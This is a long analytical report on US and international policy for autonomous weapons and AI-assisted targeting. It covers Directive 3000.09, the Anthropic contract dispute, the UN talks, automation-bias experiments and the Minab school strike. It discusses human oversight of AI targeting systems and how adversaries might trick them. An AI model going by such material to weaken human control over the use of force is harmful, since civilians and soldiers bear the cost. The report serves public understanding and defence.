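The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in January 2023. They are meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things nobody meant to hit, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

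The directive mainly requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. It also depends on the weapon's job, the time available and how the weapon might fail.

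A person can exercise judgement long before an attack. Suppose an officer checks that no merchant ships are within 50 kilometres of a patch of open sea, then releases a drone that will attack any warship it finds there in the next hour. Nobody approves the individual attack, but the officer has judged the place, the time, the type of target and the risk to civilians. The Pentagon could reasonably call that level of judgement appropriate. Releasing the same drone into a busy strait would be much harder to defend.

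Many other governments want a stricter standard. In September 2025, 42 states at the UN talks called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. That phrase has no agreed definition either.

The directive also requires realistic testing. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to end an attack and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them (Gallego, 2026). People who authorise or operate the weapons must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

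Senior officials must also review any autonomous weapon without an exemption, once before development and again before fielding, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Here is how the exemptions would apply to imaginary weapons.

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
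| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship or base | No |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from incoming drones | No |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | No, because it uses no lethal or physical force |
| A supervised gun that shoots people who approach a base | Yes, because the defensive exemptions cover only attacks on objects |
| A swarm that attacks any tank it finds in an area | Yes |

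In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the separate legal review.

The directive has no list of forbidden weapons. Even a weapon that seeks out and attacks people could in principle be allowed if senior officials approved it and lawyers found that troops could use it lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, some defence leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

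Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. It found no reports to the contrary, but also no direct Pentagon statement that there are no such weapons. This may well describe current practice accurately, but officials could change that practice by approving one weapon, without amending the directive. The reviews are also hard to follow from outside. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Pentagon that produced little information.

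### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security. The new memorandum set a 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, which passed on 3 September. As of late November, no updated text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether or how the directive has changed.

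The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. Lawmakers should find out either way, because the defence policy act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

The memorandum gives mixed clues about the new text. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or faster reviews. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon under human supervision could meet that definition even if no one approved its attacks beforehand.

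Gallego worries that a rushed update could weaken the safeguards and lead to the deaths of American troops or civilians. He also argues that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians in an allied country to get the ally to close its bases to American forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

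Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that an AI policy could be out of date within six months. The memorandum requires a yearly review, which CSIS notes is the first fixed revision schedule for the directive.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The directive covers weapons, while the Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes how staffs choose what to attack. The Joint Staff revised the doctrine in April 2026, and Bloomberg reviewed the new text for the report that NDTV carried. The revision isn't classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018.

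A new chapter on the future of targeting contains the forecasts of AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and of a possible need for "completely autonomous systems". These forecasts don't authorise any weapon, and a weapon of this kind would still need to pass the directive's review or qualify for an exemption. But they could matter long before such a weapon exists, because doctrine influences what officers train for and ask companies to build.

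The same document warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. Commanders must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools their staffs use.

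A Pentagon official denied to Bloomberg that the department's AI selects or strikes targets, and said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", without defining which decisions are critical. A statement to NOTUS went further, claiming that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's 2023 text doesn't guarantee this, because it allows weapons that select their own targets and exempts some of them from senior review. The statement may describe how the military usually works.

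### The Anthropic contract

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside Maven, was partly about whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government sets for itself. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to make its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its two limits.

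According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that AI isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. If AI became reliable enough, only the second argument would still apply.

The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how to use its tools, within the law. The June memorandum adds a practical concern, that troops could come to depend on a system that a company can switch off. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen, a former intelligence official, and Horowitz. Nguyen writes that the dispute was about who controls a system in use and what that system may lawfully do.

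How much an "any lawful use" clause rules out depends on the law. No American law bans autonomous weapons as such, and Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. For these weapons, the clause therefore permits almost everything that Anthropic wanted to forbid. It would exclude them if Congress passed a ban.

Anthropic's ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons was also narrower than some of the public debate suggested. Maven is a decision-support system, so the ban did not prevent staffs from using Claude to search intelligence or compare options for a strike. It would have applied if the Pentagon had put Claude in control of a weapon that selects its own targets.

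The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. According to The Cove, the government ended the company's federal contract on 27 February, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for Northern California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for an emergency stay on 8 April. Neither order was a final ruling on who was right.

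The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance when operations depend on the product. Horowitz questions how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

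Nguyen thinks the dispute left open who has the authority to set the limits. He would give that job to Congress.

### What Congress has proposed and passed

Congress has passed reporting requirements but no detailed limits on autonomous weapons. Most proposals for such limits are in the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, which had not become law as of October 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
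|---|---|---|
| Defence policy act for fiscal 2024 | Requires notice to Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 | Law |
| Defence policy act for fiscal 2025 | Requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029 | Law |
| Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | Would put human judgement, testing and senior review into law | Approved in committee in June 2026 |
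| House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | Would order a new directive but leave most details to the Pentagon | Approved in committee in June 2026 |
| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Would ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons | Introduced in June 2026 |

The Senate version is the most detailed. Xiaodon Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that it would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to stop an attack and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The target records would be particularly useful after a mistaken strike, because investigators could see what information the software had and how it used it.

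The bill would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. This would extend the standard to software such as Maven, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover. But the bill doesn't specify what this judgment should involve, so an officer who glanced at a list of fifty targets and pressed "approve" might still comply.

It is also unclear whether the Senate bill would forbid a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its radio link. Nobody can supervise or stop such a drone during the attack, but a manufacturer could argue that its design allows supervision whenever the link works. The committee doesn't seem to want a general ban, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

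The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, leaving it with far fewer people to do the testing.

The Senate text would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting, so software could still recommend targets for the missiles.

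The Senate version had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and its stricter rules on human judgement could disappear in negotiations with the House.

### China's narrow definition

China does not appear to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Articles in the PLA's newspaper regularly say that final decisions belong to human commanders, but the articles don't show what rules a drone unit follows. China's most specific public position is in a working paper it submitted to the UN talks in 2022. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" and lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

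| Characteristic | A weapon could fall outside the definition if |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | It only observes or jams |
| No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A person controls part of the mission |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | It has a working abort command |
| It kills regardless of conditions, setting or target | Its software attacks only certain targets |
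| It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected | Its software doesn't change during the mission |

China appears to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet its definition. Few militaries would want such a weapon, since it could attack its owner's troops and nobody could stop it. Under this definition, China could support a ban and still keep every autonomous weapon it is known to be developing.

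The ban would not cover a swarm like Atlas if its operator could call off the attack, even if the drones selected their own targets. It also would not cover the swarm if it attacked only command vehicles, because it would not kill indiscriminately. The Harpy drone, which attacks radars without an operator's approval, would stay legal for the same reason.

In China's scheme, acceptable weapons always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the law of armed conflict. Some weapons are neither acceptable nor clearly unacceptable under this scheme. For example, a drone that keeps hunting tanks after losing its radio link isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it isn't clearly unacceptable either, because it isn't indiscriminate. Swarms that fight under heavy jamming would often be in this position.

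China says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French research institute Ifri, told the newspaper that China was being deliberately ambiguous. The condition lets China support a treaty in principle without accepting a date.

### The UN talks

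The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2013 its members agreed to hold the talks, and they later set up a group of government experts. In 2023 they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). This let the experts draft possible rules before members decided whether to make them binding.

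The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology, which needs no intervention to identify, select and engage a target. This wording might cover a drone together with the server that picks its targets, which would partly match CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as part of the weapon.

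The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. The final definition may differ from the December draft, in which every agreement was provisional.

The UN General Assembly has voted on the subject several times. Its resolutions don't bind anyone, but the votes show where governments stand.

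| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, calling for urgent attention and a UN report | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained |
| October 2026, urging negotiations on rules | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Abstained |

The 2023 figures are from the United Nations record of a committee vote, and Excélsior reports the 2026 vote. Between those two votes, another resolution passed 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

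The United States changed its vote, but the proposal had also changed, and a report is easier to support than negotiations that might end in a treaty. The change still fits a broader pattern, since in November 2025 the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI generally, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, and one on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 to 8, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

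Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups wanted talks to take one year. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict or control, and those that target people directly. Its proposal would ban a swarm that targeted soldiers, though a predictable swarm that attacked only tanks could remain legal.

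The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement and about a dozen that oppose one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed.

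The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Neither the United States nor China, which had abstained a few weeks earlier, blocked the final text.

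Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They would no longer need American or Chinese consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Neither the United States nor China has joined the landmine treaty.

### The person who orders the attack

The existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons even without a new treaty. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out much of this law. China has joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts many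 of the same rules as customary law.

Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. A civilian death doesn't by itself prove a crime, and a commander who gives a reckless order isn't excused just because no civilians happened to be harmed.

The Cove gives an example in which an officer has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has never met the people who gathered the intelligence, and the legal adviser has thirty seconds to respond. According to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't settle how the legal principles apply to such a recommendation.

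Much depends on what sets the ninety-second deadline. If the target is a missile launcher about to fire at a city, there may be no time for further checks. If it is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, the military has chosen the deadline itself, and a reasonable commander would wait and look again. The confidence score doesn't settle whether to strike either, because it might indicate that the building is probably an arms depot, but it doesn't measure the risk to the families who live next door.

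A commander who uses software to attack is responsible for the order itself and can't shift that responsibility to the software. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, commanders must prevent and punish violations by their subordinates, and can be guilty themselves if they had warning of a crime and did nothing. Software isn't a subordinate in this sense, because a program can't commit a crime or face trial.

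Responsibility is less clear when a weapon does something its commander did not intend and had no reason to expect. Suppose a swarm passes every test, an officer sends it against tanks in an otherwise empty valley, and it attacks a convoy of tractors. A war crimes conviction generally requires intent or at least recklessness, and the officer may have had neither. The state might owe compensation, but quite possibly no individual would be guilty.

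Article 36 of the protocol requires states to check the legality of new weapons before using them. Legal scholars disagree about whether decision-support software needs a new review whenever its developers update or replace its model. If the Pentagon replaces Claude in Maven, for example, the new model might produce different recommendations even if the screens look the same. The Cove recommends that Australia's defence department set out when such a change requires a new review.

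It also proposes several procedures that units could try now. Before approving a strike, a commander would hear and acknowledge the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any doubts about the data. A second officer would have to agree to strikes with a higher risk to civilians. The legal adviser would begin by asking whether evidence that doesn't come from the AI shows that the target is lawful. If the unit has no such evidence, the commander can still refuse to strike.

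## Can people catch a machine's targeting errors?

A commander needs time to notice that a recommendation is bad before he or she can refuse it. At the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people working separately would have 72 seconds for each decision. If the same 1,000 decisions were spread over 24 hours, they would have about 29 minutes for each if everyone worked the whole time, or just under 10 minutes if each person worked only eight hours.

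These figures are only illustrative because the Pentagon doesn't publish how many people check its targets. In 72 seconds, a reviewer barely has time to look at a picture, read the software's label and click. In 29 minutes, they could also compare older pictures, see when an analyst last updated the file and phone someone who knows the area.

Reviewers can spend more time on difficult targets. In the one-hour case, they could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 easy targets and seven and a half minutes on each of the other 100. This works only if they can tell which 100 are difficult. In February 2026 an American database still listed a primary school in Iran as a military building, so the school might well have ended up among the 900 easy targets.

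### How often people accept wrong advice

Reviewers may not check the software's advice even when they have enough time. Automation bias can lead them to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, they gave an answer, received a second opinion from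 either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. How readily they followed the AI depended on their background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience). Those with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

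A low rate of switching isn't necessarily good, because much of the advice was right. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more background in AI made better use of the AI's corrections to their wrong answers, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

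There is much less evidence from military personnel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Before receiving any advice, the cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%.

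On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and the results are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and AI background, the rates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. At the cadets' adjusted rate, reviewers who received 50 wrong recommendations would approve about four of them.

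Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and about four ninths of the rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is too many to include only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the cadet. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust correct advice, though it is fairly good evidence that they resist wrong advice better than civilians their age.

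The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was said to have undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when it wasn't (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it would make officers easier to mislead if a manufacturer exaggerated its tests.

Errors are harder to catch in real targeting than in the experiment for at least two reasons. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a Maven user may see the software's yellow box first. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any military would knowingly accept. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.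 A reviewer may therefore barely check a recommendation that follows a long run of good ones.

Evidence from war is scarce and disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described Israel's use of Lavender, software that searches data on suspected combatants in Gaza. Officers reportedly approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. According to The Cove, the Israeli military called the published figures baseless and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They point instead to how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If that is right, more time for each review would not have fixed the problem, because reviewers were applying a standard their superiors had set.

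### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects. It mistook the Tornado for a radar-homing missile and the Navy jet for a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated system. The units routinely defaulted to the automatic settings, which made it easier for the error to lead to an attack.

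Their crews had little chance to be sceptical. Suppose the screen shows a radar-hunting missile one minute away. The missile may kill the crew if they wait for more evidence and the software is right, but they may kill a friendly pilot if they fire and it is wrong. A person whose only information comes from the software can't do much to correct it, even with perfect concentration.

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation supports a somewhat narrower claim. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian identification code, while crew members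 reported a fighter descending towards them.

The Aegis display also made the mistake easier to make. The system had the aircraft's correct altitude but showed it as a number, so the frightened crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

Always trusting the machine would probably have saved the airliner, but the Tornado would still have been shot down. Neither aircraft would reliably have been saved by always trusting the crew. Both crews needed a check that did not depend on the same system or on one person's reading of a screen. The Gettysburg's crew lacked a working check of this kind when it shot down an American jet in 2024.

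### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, children gathered around their teachers after the first missile, and the second killed more of them.

The death toll is still uncertain. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives the figures from Iranian state media and Amnesty International. The other figures come from Michigan Public's March report, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and from Bloomberg's October reporting, carried in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

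| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Michigan Public, March 2026 | At least 165 | Many |
| Bloomberg, October 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Even the lowest of these counts makes it the deadliest American targeting error for children this century, according to Bloomberg.

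The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted buildings, a football pitch and places for children to line up.

An American intelligence analyst apparently noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The main database continued to list the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the entry.

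The New York Times reportedly found that targeting officials had used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. But the football pitch was already visible in commercial images in 2019, seven years before the strike. The officials' pictures may have been older than reported, or perhaps nobody recognised what they showed.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the files on mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later. This order makes sense for finding a missile launcher that moves every night, but it can miss changes in who uses a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

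The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon opened the formal investigation in March, and the investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. KEYT reports that an official explained the later delay by saying that the failures went back years and needed further study.

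By October the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The House and Senate defence bills would both require the Pentagon to hand over the report. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site summarising an article in The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed.

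A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The United States denies that it was. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a court would need to convict.

### What part did AI play?

Public evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack it, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The military's database had listed the site as a base for years, and staff relying on that entry could have made the same mistake with paper maps.

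Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Maven gave no warning about the school, and they may have taken that to mean the target was sound. That would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment did not measure.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. If so, some staff were relying on a check that no one had agreed to provide.

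CNN's sources, by contrast, said the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources blamed "expediency" in the rush to build target lists and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. One source said "it was obviously old info".

Both accounts could be true. Some people at Central Command may have expected software to catch old data, while others overrode software that did catch it. In that case, the strike involved both too much trust in one program and too little attention to another.

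The Bloomberg and CNN accounts both depend on anonymous officials. Most other articles repeat one of the two, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. Satellite images support the claim that outdated data led to the strike, so the evidence for it is strong. The claim that staff relied too much on AI has weaker evidence, and the Pentagon could strengthen or refute it by publishing the report.

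### Fewer people to do the checking

In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian casualties, which called for mapping where civilians were and studying the risks more closely before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. About 200 people had worked on the mission, and former staff say the administration eliminated around 90% of it. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few of the posts.

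One person working 24 hours without sleep to check the first day's 1,000 or so targets for civilians would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people splitting the work would have about 14 minutes for each. The comparison is rough, since planners had chosen many of the targets well before the war, but it gives an idea of how much having nine fewer people can reduce the time for each check.

Current and former officials told ProPublica, which published Allam's article, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That is plausible, but the full team might still have missed the school, because somebody would have had to look beyond the main database.

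At a hearing on military AI held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and stop it in time. The person who approves a strike often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the software, but remains formally responsible.

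Faster software doesn't have to cause this. Maven does much of the data gathering that used to take up almost all of an analyst's day, so it could leave people with more time to think. Whether it does depends on how commanders use the hours they save. If a staff that used to prepare 100 targets a day can now do it in two hours, it can spend the rest of the day checking them. But if it prepares 1,000 targets instead, each may get no more attention than before, and perhaps less.

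### Would more software help?

Several targeting experts think the lesson of Minab is to use more automation. NDTV describes their example, a program that compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and passes anything odd to a person. This is a good idea and would take little staff time. Suppose a program flags 60 out of 1,000 targets because they are within 100 metres of a school, clinic or mosque. Twenty people, each checking one target at a time for half an hour, could review all 60 in 90 minutes.

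Such a check might well have flagged the school if the map showed it. Software that compared new satellite images with old ones might also have detected the fence or the football pitch. Nobody appears to have published a test of either check on the Minab site. Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag information that could disqualify a target.

But if CNN's sources are right, another warning might not have been enough. A warning about a record's age alone is easy to ignore when many of the records are old. It would be much harder to ignore a warning that the building may be a school. The Pentagon could also make the software block a strike until a named officer has looked at a recent picture and written down why the target is still valid. Commanders in a hurry would dislike this, and an officer could still approve carelessly, but investigators would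 at least know which officer had looked at which picture.

The experiments suggest that reviewers could record their own judgement of an image before seeing the software's label, as the cadets did. Supervisors could also insert known errors into the software's recommendations during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. Both measures take time, but they would show whether human review works, which a count of approvals can't do.

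Defenders of automation also point out, correctly, that machines don't tire or panic. Software would not have lost track of whether Flight 655 was climbing, and it can check the thousandth target as thoroughly as the first. But it can also repeat a mistake just as consistently. If a rule treats every building inside a former base as military, the program will classify the school, the clinic and the workers' flats there as military too.

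The most sensible arrangement is for people and software to check each other. Software can examine every record for dates, map entries and contradictions, a task that bores people and makes them careless. People can then spend their time on the cases that remain unclear. This arrangement fails if the military treats the software's check as a reason to remove the human reviewers.

### Doubt, context and refusal

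Software can report uncertainty, such as a 70% chance that a vehicle is a launcher. It is less likely to flag an error in something its designers took for granted. A person looking at the Minab file might have wondered why a naval base needed a football pitch with painted walls around it, even if the screen had no field for schools. The analyst in 2019 seems to have had a similar doubt, but it never reached the people choosing targets.

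People also know things that aren't in the database. The strike took place on a Saturday, when most American schools are closed but this Iranian one was open. A planner who knew about the school and the Iranian school week could have delayed an attack on the neighbouring base until night. Peter Layton, a researcher cited by The Cove, argues that AI gives more weight to what can be counted and leads its users towards easier targets. Developers can add school timetables to a database, but someone must first realise they are relevant.

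A person can also refuse to attack. One author, writing in The Cove as someone who has had to make such decisions, tells Australian officers, "You can say no." The article also suggests questions for legal advisers, including what the commander would ask with ten more seconds, which gives an officer a chance to voice a doubt before approving the strike.

Developers can program a weapon to hold its fire when it detects a red cross or when its confidence score is low, but only for reasons they thought of beforehand. An officer can refuse because an order seems unlawful, the intelligence seems too convenient, or the target turns out to be a wedding. If 20 people each have to approve part of a target list, any of them can stop a strike, but only one person can if a single officer approves the whole list, and no one can if the list needs no approval.

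Refusing to act on a machine's advice can do harm, and people sometimes refuse for bad reasons. An officer who distrusts a correct warning may let a missile hit a ship. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that errors will be stopped. According to CNN, commanders at Central Command saw warnings about old data and went ahead.

A military can keep a person at every screen and still leave them little chance to reject a target. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior leaders would be at fault. Commanders could also judge reviewers by how many targets they clear each hour, which would make a reviewer who stops to ask about a building look slow.

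## How do networked weapons fail when the enemy interferes?

The outdated record behind the strike on the school in Minab arose without enemy interference. In a war, the enemy will also try to cause errors by hiding real targets, planting false ones or cutting weapons off from their operators. Engineers understand the main causes of failure well, and each has a partial defence.

| Cause | What the system does wrong | Main defence | Where the defence falls short |
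|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions unlike the training data | Misses an object or gives it the wrong label | Training on more varied pictures, and monitoring for change | Nobody can photograph every condition in advance |
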